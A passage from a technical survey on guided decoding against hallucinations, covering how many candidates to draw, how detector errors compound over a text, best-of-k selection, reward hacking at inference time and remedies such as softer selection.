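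Checking selectively saves computation and also gives the detector fewer chances to raise a false alarm. In a test on biographies of another 183 people, the response rate fell from 48.6% to 16.4% when the detector checked every token, and the remaining biographies contained fewer facts. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of clean chunks, a text of 50 clean chunks has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

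*HALMES* (2026), a system for vision-language models, addresses the same problem by scoring short runs of tokens instead of single ones. It also applies a double threshold so that a brief jump in the score is less likely to trigger an intervention.

### Rejecting tokens with weak links to earlier text

In *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) check every token using saliency, which is each attention weight multiplied by its gradient. The gradient measures how much a small change in the weight would affect the prediction, so it depends on which token the model is predicting. Saliency can therefore differ between candidate tokens that share the same attention weights, whereas the Lookback Lens cannot distinguish them.

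The system draws candidate tokens one at a time from the most probable ones. It accepts the first token whose saliency towards the earlier output is at least 60% of the recent average. If none passes within the allowed number of tries, it takes the candidate with the highest saliency.

On COCO images, this reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with a hallucinated object from 48.0% to 36.5%, and of Qwen2-VL captions from 25.0% to 20.5%. Adding a second technique, which strengthens attention to recent words, lowered these shares to 35.6% and 19.3%. The combined result for LLaVA-1.5 is close to the 35.3% that Zhang and colleagues list for REVERSE. Recall was about 75% for both, but REVERSE's captions were shorter, averaging 70 in length compared with 98.

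Saliency is based on nearly the opposite idea from the Lookback Lens, since Zhang and colleagues expect hallucinations when the model's earlier output has too little influence. The two ideas are compatible, because the Lookback Lens also has negative heads. Saliency can miss confident errors, though. Zhang and colleagues show a hallucinated token that had high saliency and would have passed.

### The first acceptable draw or the best of several

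REVERSE keeps the first new phrase that passes, and the saliency method usually keeps the first token that does. Monitoring Decoding compares several paths and keeps the best one. HalluCana combines the two rules by removing candidates that fail and ranking the rest.

If draws are independent, the chance that the first accepted draw is clean is:

P(clean | accepted) = q × a / (q × a + (1 − q) × b)

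Here q is the share of draws that are clean, a is the share of clean draws that pass, and b is the share of hallucinated draws that pass. With the detector from the earlier example, which accepted 73 of 100 chunks, 63 of them clean, the first accepted draw would be clean 86% of the time, after an average of 1.4 draws. The formula does not include the number of retries, and allowing 50 instead of five would hardly change the result, because sampling stops at the first draw that passes, even if it is hallucinated.

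Keeping the best-scoring of k candidate chunks uses the detector's full score rather than only whether it raises an alarm. If the scores of clean and hallucinated chunks follow two bell curves of equal width, the same detector would pick a clean chunk about 86% of the time from two candidates and 98% from eight.

The comparison depends on the threshold. If the threshold were so strict that only one draw in eight passed, the system would produce a clean chunk about 99% of the time in this model, with the same average number of draws as the best of eight. Stopping early is efficient because the system doesn't keep drawing once it has a very good candidate for a chunk. Kalayci and colleagues use the same effect for complete answers.

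The strict threshold wins in this example because every chunk is equally difficult and a given score means the same thing in each one. In real text, an unusual name or a rare word can lower the score of every candidate, including clean ones. Ranking still works because only the order of the scores matters, but a fixed threshold rejects good candidates until the system runs out of attempts or the model writes something blander that passes.

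## How many candidates are worth drawing

Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is free of hallucinations, but it also gives the detector more chances to rank a hallucinated one highest. The benefit of drawing more therefore depends on the detector, and past some point extra candidates can make the text worse.

### From one candidate to two

Suppose the model draws k candidates independently from the same point in the text, and each is clean with probability p. All of them contain a hallucination with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

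coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each candidate independently has a probability p = 0.7 of being clean, the chance that at least one is clean (the coverage) is 91% for two candidates, 99.2% for four and above 99.9% for eight. Guided decoding picks a clean candidate this often only if the detector ranks a clean one first whenever there is one.

For two candidates and an imperfect detector, the result depends on p and on A, the chance that the detector scores a clean candidate above a hallucinated one from the same point. Both candidates are clean with probability p², and then the detector cannot choose wrongly. Exactly one is clean with probability 2p(1 − p), and the detector picks it with probability A:

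P(kept candidate is clean) = p² + 2p(1 − p)A

With p = 0.7, the chance is 0.49 + 0.42A, which is 0.77 for A = 0.66, 0.86 for A = 0.87 and 0.91 for a perfect ranking (A = 1). With a detector that guesses (A = 0.5), the chance is 0.70, the same as for a single draw.

The gain from drawing a second candidate simplifies to p(1 − p)(2A − 1). It is largest when half the candidates are clean and small when nearly all or nearly none are. With A = 0.66, a second candidate adds 6.7 percentage points at p = 0.7 but only 1.5 at p = 0.95.

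### Beyond two candidates

With three or more candidates, A no longer settles the result, because the winner has to beat several rivals at once. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the general formula:

P(kept candidate is clean) = k × p × average of H(Y)^(k − 1)

Y is the score of a random clean candidate, and H(Y) is the share of all candidates that score below it. Any of the k candidates can win. For a given candidate to be a clean winner, it must be clean, which has probability p, and the other k − 1 must all score lower.

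The table applies this formula to p = 0.7, assuming that the scores of clean and hallucinated candidates follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Candidates | Coverage, % | Kept candidate clean, A = 0.66, % | Kept candidate clean, A = 0.87, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 91 | 77 | 86 |
| 4 | 99 | 81 | 94 |
| 8 | >99.9 | 85 | 97 |
| 16 | >99.9 | 87 | 99 |
| 32 | >99.9 | 89 | 99 |

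With the weaker detector, the first eight candidates add 15 points and the next 24 add only four more. Two candidates with the better detector do about as well as eight with the weaker one.

The bell curves are optimistic about large numbers, because they imply that a high enough score is almost certain proof of a clean candidate. Real detectors can give their very highest scores to hallucinations. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out what happens then. Their analysis uses the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of clean candidates that pass against the share of hallucinated ones that pass as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. Let m be the slope of the curve at its strict end, meaning how many times as likely a clean candidate is to get a top score as a hallucinated one. As the number of candidates grows, the clean share approaches:

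mp / (mp + 1 − p)

With m = 5, this limit is 92% at p = 0.7 and 36% at p = 0.1. Keeping the best of k candidates and retrying until one passes an ever stricter threshold both lead to this limit.

AUROC is the area under the whole ROC curve, so two detectors can have the same AUROC but different slopes at the strict end. They would do equally well with two candidates but could perform very differently with a hundred. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for this reason, results with few candidates generally cannot predict results with many. Whatever accuracy a team has measured up to some number of candidates, the measurements are consistent both with a detector that would eventually select only correct answers and with one that would eventually select only wrong ones. Even if the ROC curve has the usual shape, flattening steadily from left to right, drawing more candidates could yield anything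 from no further gain to perfect accuracy.

### Pooled AUROC and ranking at one point

A published AUROC is usually not A, because it pools items from many prompts. As an extreme example, suppose a detector scores every candidate for an easy article at 0.9 and every candidate for a hard article at 0.3, and 90% of the easy candidates are clean but only 10% of the hard ones are. With equal numbers of easy and hard candidates, the pooled AUROC is 90%. But all the scores within each article are tied, so A is 50% and extra candidates don't help.

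Iyengar measured a much smaller gap on real data, using a language model to estimate whether proposed fixes to software problems in SWE-Bench Verified were correct. The AUROC was 79% when pooled across problems and 75% within a single problem. The pooled figure was higher because easier problems got higher scores on average. At p = 0.7 with two candidates, using the lower AUROC reduces the expected success rate by less than two points.

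Pooling can also understate A, because a rare name can lower the scores of all the candidates for one sentence without changing their order.

A is unknown for the Lookback Lens. Chuang and colleagues tested the detector on one greedy response per prompt, so their data contain no competing candidates from the same point. The best available substitute for A is the detector's 66% score on windows from an unfamiliar task.

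### Retrying until a candidate passes

Triggered systems that keep the first acceptable draw follow the acceptance formula given earlier. If the detector accepts a share a of clean candidates and a share b of hallucinated ones, the clean share of accepted text is:

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If a detector accepts correct chunks with probability a = 0.9 and hallucinated ones with probability b = 0.4, the share of accepted chunks that are correct depends on p, the probability that the model draws a correct chunk. The share is 0.63/0.75 = 0.84 at p = 0.7 and 0.09/0.45 = 0.20 at p = 0.1, regardless of how many retries the system is allowed. A detector that does well where the model is mostly right can therefore pass mostly hallucinations where the model is mostly wrong.

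Retries do change how often the system produces anything. At p = 0.1, a single attempt yields accepted clean text 9% of the time, an accepted hallucination 36% of the time and nothing 55% of the time. With up to five attempts, these figures become 19%, 76% and 5%, so most of the cases that would have produced nothing produce an accepted hallucination instead.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this trade-off for computer programs. Language models wrote solutions to the HumanEval programming problems, and the benchmark's unit tests served as the detector. A larger set of hidden tests showed which accepted programs were correct. A correct program earned one point, an accepted but faulty program lost a fixed number of points, and an unsolved problem counted as zero.

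When the penalty for a faulty program was four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even though there was no penalty for making more attempts. With a high enough penalty for faulty programs, the best number was zero. Stroebl and colleagues found that later attempts were riskier than early ones because the easy problems had been solved by then. The exact limits are specific to programming and those tests, but the reasoning applies to any detector that accepts some hallucinations. A reader who would rather have no date than a wrong one faces the same tradeoff.

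The values of a and b are also not fixed for a given detector. Iyengar found that the HumanEval tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o, a stronger model that made fewer errors.

A similar effect appeared in scores for maths answers. With 16 of 19 scoring models, wrong answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter version. The effect disappeared once Iyengar reset the threshold for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A triggered system therefore needs a new threshold when its writing model changes. Keeping the best of several candidates avoids this problem because it needs no threshold.

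### Small gains add up over a text

The formulas so far apply to one chunk. If a text has 12 chunks and each is independently clean with probability 0.95, the whole text is clean with probability 0.95^12, or 54%. Raising the per-chunk probability by two points, to 0.97, raises the probability for the whole text by 15 points, to 69%.

Two candidates are enough for this improvement if A is about 0.71. With a perfect ranking, two candidates would make each chunk clean 99.75% of the time and the whole text clean 97% of the time. These figures only illustrate the size of the effect, because they treat chunks as independent and Chakrabarti found that errors cluster.

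Compounding also makes it hard to find the best number of candidates by testing single chunks. Raising the rate of clean chunks from 97.0% to 97.5% would produce about 4% more clean texts, which could justify drawing a few extra candidates. But a test would need more than 8,000 labelled chunks per setting to distinguish that half-point difference from chance.

The harm from a poor detector compounds in the same way. If its choices lower the rate from 95 to 93% per chunk, the share of clean texts falls from 54 to 42%. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, which studies scorers for unfinished text, describes this as error amplification, in which seemingly harmless scoring errors can grow into complete failures over the course of a text. It examines backtracking as a possible remedy, which would let a system undo earlier choices, as the basic loop cannot.

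### Measured gains from more candidates

Few teams have varied only the number of candidates. Chuang and colleagues used eight throughout, and Deng and colleagues changed another setting along with the number.

Chang and colleagues varied the number of options in Monitoring Decoding on closed-book TriviaQA questions. Accuracy rose sharply when the system considered two options instead of one, and changed little beyond six. Each option is a next token that the system tries on each path while it rebuilds a rejected chunk, so these numbers are not comparable to eight complete chunks. With one option per position, the system can only write the greedy chunk again, so the jump from one to two shows the value of having any choice.

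The early plateau may come from the search method. Chang and colleagues point out that the system keeps only two paths after each token, so with six options on each path it scores 12 and drops 10. A seventh option is also usually a token with very low probability under the writing model. With random samples of whole chunks, adding candidates could keep helping for longer.

*Features as Rewards* reports gains up to 256 samples, in a different kind of task. While Gemma-3-12B writes a long factual answer, one probe marks each checkable claim and another estimates how likely it is to be hallucinated. When the estimate is high enough, the model reviews the claim in a separate context, decides whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a short text to carry out that decision. The system samples this step many times and chooses the action by majority vote. Among the samples with that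 action, it keeps the one that scores best on a further probe, with separate probes for retractions and corrections.

As the number of samples grew to 256, the system corrected or retracted a growing share of the flagged hallucinations. When Gemma's own written grades from 1 to 10 replaced the probe scores, the share rose only slightly, and at 256 samples it was nearly 15 percentage points lower than with the probes. Both methods chose from the same samples, so the difference must come from the scoring. The probes read the same model's internal activations, which apparently contain a better ranking than the model can express in its written grades. Ties may explain part of the gap, since 256 samples share only ten possible grades.

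These results are little help in deciding how many ordinary continuations to draw. The system samples only after a probe has flagged a claim, and a model that does not know the right answer can still succeed by retracting what it wrote, whereas an ordinary chunk has to continue the text. Drawing more samples also makes the majority vote more stable, so some of the improvement may not come from the probes' ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the probes' training data and graded the results, which favours the probes in the comparison with Gemma's own grades.

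Sampling also contributed little to the complete system, which reduced hallucinations by 58% with 32 samples per flagged claim and only slightly less with one. Most of the reduction, 35 of the 58 points, came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, after which the model made fewer unsupported claims. Even with 32 samples, the probes caught 56% of the remaining hallucinations and the system dealt properly with 58% of those, so about a third of the remaining hallucinations were resolved.

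When candidates are complete answers to maths problems, selection can fail on many problems even though one of the candidates is correct. Iyengar reports that on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, at least one of up to 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct was correct for 98% of problems. The share solved by choosing the most common answer stayed near 43%.

The choice of scorer mattered more than the number of answers in some of Iyengar's tests. On MATH-500, with four to 64 answers to choose from, the answer with the highest combined score from many scoring models was correct 86 to 93% of the time. Accuracy was about 81% when language model judges accepted or rejected each answer instead. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a single judge's verdict did better, at 46 to 49% compared with about 43% for the combined score.

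Adjusting the model that generates the candidates can be more efficient than drawing more of them. *CarBoN* (Tang, Chen and Cavallaro, 2025) draws some candidates normally, then adjusts the model's token probabilities towards the highest-scoring ones and draws the rest from the adjusted model. On MATH-500, 64 answers drawn this way matched or beat 256 ordinary ones for all four models shown.

The adjustment raises p in the formulas above only if the high-scoring samples really are better. Tang and colleagues' proof assumes that the adjustment makes the best answer more probable. If the detector gives a particular hallucination high scores, the adjustment would make that hallucination more common.

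### When extra candidates select the detector's mistakes

The more candidates a detector scores, the more likely it is that the top-scoring one won because the detector overestimated it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality reward hacking.

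A small example shows how few mistakes this takes. Out of every 100 candidates, suppose a detector gives its top score to just one, which is hallucinated. It gives 65 a middle score, and 56 of those are clean. The remaining 34 get a low score, and 14 of those are clean. In total 70 are clean, and the detector's AUROC is 72%. If the system breaks ties at random, the kept candidate is clean this often:

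| Candidates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept candidate clean, % | 70 | 79 | 82 | 79 | 73 | 62 |

Drawing four candidates per chunk works best, and drawing 32 works worse than no selection. The cause is the candidates that the detector misjudges, which barely affect its AUROC because they are only one in a hundred.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that as the number of candidates grows, the average true quality of the winner changes direction at most once. If it does change, it usually goes from rising to falling, but a detector that is misleading at moderate scores and reliable at the highest ones can make it fall first and then rise. The proof requires only that the scores can be put in a continuous order and that true quality is bounded.

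In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found that drawing more candidates first raised and then lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated up to 512 answers to each problem, and a general reward model selected one. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with all 512. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, orderly but wrong solution first out of 1,000 and a short, correct answer to another problem 976th. A hallucination detector that favours a certain style could fail in the same way, since a fluent, confident sentence can still contain an invented figure.

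The closest parallel to the chunk-by-chunk loop is from robotics. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot control model generate up to 75 short sequences of actions. A simulator scored each sequence for progress and safety, the robot carried out the start of the best one, and the process repeated. They deliberately introduced errors into the simulator and compared its scores with those from an accurate one.

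In one test on saved decisions, the system considered only actions that the faulty simulator predicted to be safe. It chose an action that was actually unsafe 95 times when given the first five candidates at each decision, and 161 times when given all 75. No rule that relies on the simulator's safety predictions could have removed these actions, because the simulator had predicted no violation.

More candidates still helped on average. Over all 60 test cases, going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks that the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% with the faulty simulators and to 49.8% with an accurate one, so the errors removed about half of the benefit. Some groups of tasks got worse, though. In one set involving human safety, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, but each figure comes from 50 attempts, and Khattar and colleagues picked this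 set because the effect was strong.

For text, the candidate counts in these studies are mostly far larger than the eight in the Lookback Lens. But a loop chooses again at every chunk, and each round is another chance to select a misjudged candidate. With the detector in the small example, one round of eight includes a top-scoring hallucination 8% of the time, and over 12 rounds this happens at least once in 62% of texts. A number of candidates that seems safe for a single choice can therefore be too high for a long text.

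### Remedies

Softer selection gives the highest-scoring candidate the best chance of winning instead of certainty. In the version that Khalaf and colleagues studied, the chance of keeping a candidate is:

P(candidate i) = e^(λ × score of i) / sum of e^(λ × score) over all candidates

At λ = 0, the system chooses each candidate with equal probability. If three candidates score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their chances of being chosen are 60%, 37% and 3% at λ = 5, and 88%, 12% and almost 0% at λ = 20. With a very large λ, the system almost always chooses the highest-scoring candidate, as in ordinary selection.

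Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to a single prompt, after deliberately reversing the scores of the top few per cent. When the top 5% were reversed, the best value of λ raised true quality by about 10% over ordinary selection with about 50 or more candidates. The benefits were smaller in the robot experiments, where conditions were less artificial. With 75 candidates, softer selection raised the rate of safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0% for one type of simulator error, from 47.8 to 52.2% for another and from 44.5 to 45.8% for the third. This benefit is plausible but uncertain, because each figure comes from 600 attempts, which makes the standard error of a difference nearly three points, and because Khattar and colleagues report the best of four settings.

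A penalty for unfamiliar candidates addresses the cause more directly, on the theory that a scorer is least reliable on text unlike anything it has seen. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unusual, so its error can serve as a measure of unfamiliarity:

adjusted score = reward score − λ × prediction error

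They trained this network only on GSM8K answers and tried it on two harder benchmarks as well. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | Reward score, best number of answers | Reward score, 512 answers | Reward score with penalty, 512 answers | Penalty alone, 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

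The penalty prevented most of the fall on GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, the system did better when it kept the most familiar-looking answer, regardless of reward score. Yu and colleagues think this is because the reward model is misleading on problems that are too hard for it. If so, the penalty mainly limits the damage from a bad reward model.

Some of the improvement may also come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final number in a particular form, and typical answers use that form, so the penalty favours answers that do. Typicality may not be a reliable way to detect hallucinations, because a common misconception looks typical and a correct but unusual name from the source text may not.

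Using several detectors instead of one helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar tested this with eight language model judges, and the acceptance formula explains the results. The clean share of accepted text depends on the detector only through the ratio b/a, so adding detectors helps if it lowers that ratio. On MATH-500, a third of 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A majority vote over nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, accepted 5% more wrong answers and 3% more correct ones than a single verdict, and the share of problems solved barely changed. On GPQA, the majority vote accepted 25% fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones, which raised the share of problems solved by 1.2 points with four candidates and 4.8 with 64.

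Recalibrating the scores is less dependable. Khattar and colleagues adjusted the weights the system gave to safety and progress, separately for each type of simulator error. This restored the lost performance on the human-safety tasks. Across the wider set of tasks, it changed little for one type of error and made both safety and completion worse for another.

The simplest remedy is to stop at the right number of candidates. Because true quality changes direction at most once, Khalaf and colleagues can calculate the best number, or the best λ, from a set of examples with both detector scores and reliable quality labels. Iyengar's method also uses labelled examples, typically with eight to 64 samples per problem, to predict the success of each possible setting and pick the best. On new problems, the settings it chose were within 0.8 points of the best possible in every test, but its forecasts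 were less accurate. When the system kept the top-scoring of up to 16 attempts at a software problem, the forecasts were off by 3.3 points on average, compared with 1.6 for a simple curve fitted to the early results.

A similar trial for guided decoding would need several labelled candidates from each point in a text, which the datasets behind the Lookback Lens do not contain. With 16 labelled candidates at each of several hundred points, a team could calculate A directly and work out how often the kept chunk would be clean for any number of candidates up to 16, without a separate run for each number.

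## When no candidate is clean

In guided decoding, every candidate for a chunk may contain a hallucination, or the detector may reject every candidate. In the first case, no ranking can help, and an always-on system adds a hallucination to the text without warning. In the second, some of the rejected candidates may be clean.

The cases where the detector rejects every candidate can overlap little with the cases where every candidate is hallucinated. The detector from the earlier example passes 63 of 70 clean chunks and 10 of 30 hallucinated ones. Suppose its results on eight candidates are independent. If all eight are hallucinated, the chance that it rejects them all is only (2/3)^8, or 4%, so at least one passes 96% of the time. If it does reject all eight, there is still a 91% chance that at least one is clean.

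That last figure depends on an assumption that is probably wrong, namely that every chunk is equally hard.

### Why the average misleads

If each candidate has a 0.7 chance of being clean on every chunk, all eight draws fail with probability 0.3^8, or about 7 times in 100,000. Suppose instead that 70% of chunks always come out clean and 30% never do. The average candidate is still clean 70% of the time, but the system fails on 30% of chunks, however many candidates it draws.

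Real text presumably lies between these extremes. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that any spread in difficulty lowers coverage below what it would be if every chunk had the average difficulty. For example, suppose each candidate has a 0.9 chance of being clean for half the chunks and a 0.5 chance for the other half. Two draws both fail 1% of the time on the easy chunks and 25% on the hard ones, which averages 13%, compared with 9% if the chance were 0.7 for every chunk.

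The table gives the percentage of chunks with no clean candidate. In all three columns, 70% of candidates are clean on average.

| Candidates | Equal difficulty | Mixed difficulty | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 9 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 12 | 30 |
| 8 | 0.007 | 7.7 | 30 |
| 16 | <0.001 | 4.8 | 30 |

The middle column uses a beta distribution, a standard way to model a probability that varies from case to case. Its spread gives a correlation of 0.5 between the outcomes of two draws for the same chunk. Bay and Yearick measured correlations of 0.41 to 0.61 between attempts at the same maths problem. Each failure raises the probability that the next draw fails, because it is evidence that the chunk is hard. The first draw fails 30% of the time, the second 65% of the time if the first did, and the eighth 91% of the time if the first seven did. Halving the failure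 rate takes about 2.7 times as many candidates.

Difficulty also changes what a full set of rejections means. In the all-or-nothing case, the detector would almost never reject eight clean candidates in a row, so eight rejections would nearly always mean that the chunk has no clean candidate. The detector's average accuracy is therefore not enough to determine whether to trust a full set of rejections.

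An average success rate can be a poor guide to how often every attempt at a problem fails. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 solutions from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. About 27% of the solutions were correct. If all the problems were equally hard, 256 attempts would practically never all fail, but 12% of the problems had no correct solution. A problem's success rate hardly changed between five separate sessions, so the failures came from the problems and not from unlucky runs.

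### Ten more tries at a failed problem

Chuang and colleagues acknowledge this limit of the Lookback Lens but don't report how often all eight candidates were wrong. A test with a different detector separates cases where no candidate was correct from cases where a correct candidate wasn't chosen, but it uses whole maths solutions instead of chunks.

In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained TokenHD, a detector that estimates the probability that each token is part of an error. They had GPT-4o-mini write ten new solutions to each MATH-500 problem it had first got wrong. For 43.6% of these problems, none of the ten solutions was correct.

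The detector then chose one of the ten solutions. The team tried three ways to combine the token scores into one score per solution:

| Way of choosing | Correct solution chosen, % |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 25.8 |
| Lowest average error probability | 31.8 |
| Lowest average over the worst 10% of tokens | 34.3 |
| Lowest error probability of any single token | 35.2 |
| Perfect choice | 56.4 |

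The best rule found a correct solution for 62.4% of the problems that had a correct candidate. Oddly, it scores a solution by its least suspicious token, and its lead over the worst-10% rule is small. With this rule, the system still failed on 64.8% of all problems. About two-thirds of those failures were problems with no correct candidate, so a perfect detector would have fixed only the remaining third.

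These problems are harder than average because GPT-4o-mini had already failed them once, and a chunk of a few words is much easier to get right than a complete solution. But a chunk has to continue the text before it, including any errors, whereas each of the ten solutions started from scratch.

### A thousand wrong answers

On closed-book questions, a system can have no correct answer to select even after many draws. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, who wrote particular books, the makers of products and the record labels of musicians. Each model answered every question 1,000 times at temperature 1. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. On questions like these, an eight-candidate system would therefore have no correct answer to select more than half the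 time.

The team chose facts that are hard to guess and dropped the roughly 8% of questions for which every sampled answer was correct, so the rate for ordinary questions is likely to be lower. Sampling more answers would have added little. On questions about authors, the last 200 of Mistral-7B's 1,000 answers added only 0.003 to the total probability that the sampled answers covered.

The models sometimes encoded a correct answer that was missing from their samples. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe to score answers from each model's hidden states, then manually added the correct answer to the sampled ones. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers gave 12% more correct answers than greedy decoding. They estimate that a further 40% gain would have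 been possible if the models had sampled the answers that the probe would have picked.

Larger models store many more facts but still have trouble recalling them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to that fact and had it supply the missing name or date. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction, such as where a band first played and which band first played there.

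The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26 to 34%. When they reasoned before answering, failures fell to 11 to 12%. These figures overstate how often every sample is wrong, because the team drew eight answers to each of four questions per fact and counted the fact as recalled only if most of the gradable answers to each question were correct.

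None of this gives a rate for chunks of longer text. Answering a question requires one particular fact, but a model writing a biography can leave out the subject's spouse and write about something else. Coverage could therefore be much higher in open text, where some candidates may be clean because they omit the difficult fact.

### When every sample repeats the same error

Some hallucinations are guesses that vary from sample to sample, like DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. The disagreement between candidates is a warning, and another draw might be right. Other hallucinations are confident errors, which a model repeats in nearly every sample, so the candidates agree and further draws rarely fix the mistake.

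Several teams have found such errors:

- *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes 17 wrong answers, nine from DeepSeek and eight from Sonnet. Three further samples all supported the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's cases and two of Sonnet's. One concerned the historical origin of the ambulance.
- *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examines GPT-4.1 on GPQA, whose science questions are multiple-choice. In 28% of distinct cases the model was confidently wrong for everyone who ran the test, and in 50% it was confidently wrong for at least one person. Part of this came from the order of the options, since a smaller version of the model tended to avoid option D whatever it contained. A few questions also seemed ambiguous or mislabelled.
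- *HACK* (2025) looks at hallucinations that models produce even though they have the relevant knowledge. Between 9 and 43% of these came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

Larger models may not solve the problem. According to *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), errors that vary between samples become much rarer as models grow, but errors that repeat across samples stay about as common or increase. If so, resampling can fix a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

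### Do detectors miss the same errors?

A repeated error would do less harm if the detector reliably caught it, because the system could then stop or try something else. But a detector that relies on a model's internal signals may classify an error as correct because the model makes it consistently.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten fairly small models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. For each question, accuracy was the probability that the model gave the correct option. The team compared the predictions with accuracy and with the model's consistency:

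consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options, a measure of how spread out they are, and M is the number of options. If a model gives 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its consistency is 0.88 but its accuracy is 0.01.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). Training raised the correlation to 0.73 on held-out topics. But on medical questions, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more closely with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It predicted high accuracy for many questions on which it reliably chose a wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, even though its accuracy on many questions was lower.

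Arithmetic gave the opposite result, with correlations of 0.99 for accuracy and 0.84 for consistency. This is probably because the test questions closely resembled the training questions. Across all the datasets, predictions tracked accuracy on questions similar to the training data and consistency on less familiar ones.

This suggests that a detector trained on one set of topics could give high scores to confident errors on another. The evidence is indirect because the models made their predictions before answering and were not ranking candidates. *Too Consistent to Detect* is closer to the loop's task because it tests methods for detecting wrong answers. All four types of method struggled with repeated errors.

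However, detectors don't always give the model's most likely answer the highest score. In 9% of Gekhman and colleagues' questions, the probe ranked first a true answer that the model had never sampled. These studies also concern closed-book answers, whereas a detector that compares text with a source has evidence from outside the model and may catch a false statement that every candidate repeats.

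Repetition also changes how often an error gets through the retries. If eight candidates each contained a different hallucination, the detector in the first example would pass at least one of them 96% of the time. If all eight made the same claim in the same words, the retries would in effect be a single check, and the detector would pass the claim 33% of the time. Repeated errors are therefore easier to stop if the detector scores them like other errors. If it scores them as highly as clean text, it would pass them 90% of the time.

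A second model can help because models often make different confident errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* adds a probe on another model's hidden states, which greatly improved the detection of repeated errors for three model families. Using a second model to supply some of the candidates might improve coverage for the same reason.

### Keeping the best of a bad set or going back

When every candidate scores low, plain always-on resampling keeps the highest-scoring one. This is sensible if the low scores are a false alarm, because the set then contains a clean candidate that the detector may still rank first, but it is a poor choice if every candidate is hallucinated. The detector scores only how likely a candidate is to contain an error, so for a bridge that opened in 1932 it might prefer "in 1873" to the less serious error "in 1931". The error also stays in the text, where later chunks can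 build on it.

Going back further can let the model avoid the claim. After "The bridge opened in", almost any continuation has to give a date or a place. If the system returns to "The bridge", the model can instead write that the bridge crosses the harbour. REVERSE goes back further when local retries keep failing, and attaches a warning if it runs out of attempts. Going back helps less with a confident error, because the model is likely to make the same claim again a few words later.

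### Changing the prompt

Changing the prompt can make each candidate more likely to be correct, which extra draws from the same prompt cannot do. Telling the model where it went wrong seems to help only slightly. In a second experiment on failed MATH-500 problems, Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini its incorrect solution and up to three attempts to correct it.

| Information given with the wrong solution | Corrected on first attempt, % | Corrected within three, % |
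|---|---|---|
| Only that the answer is wrong | 8.5 | 16.9 |
| Suspect paragraphs marked | 8.9 | 19.1 |
| Suspect tokens marked by TokenHD | 11.4 | 19.9 |
| True errors marked | 14.4 | 20.3 |

TokenHD's marks worked almost as well as the true error locations over three attempts, but even the true locations improved the result by only 3.4 points over using no marks. On most of these problems, the model could not correct the error even when given its location. The test also stopped as soon as an answer was correct, which requires knowing the right answer. A real system would have to use its detector to decide when to stop.

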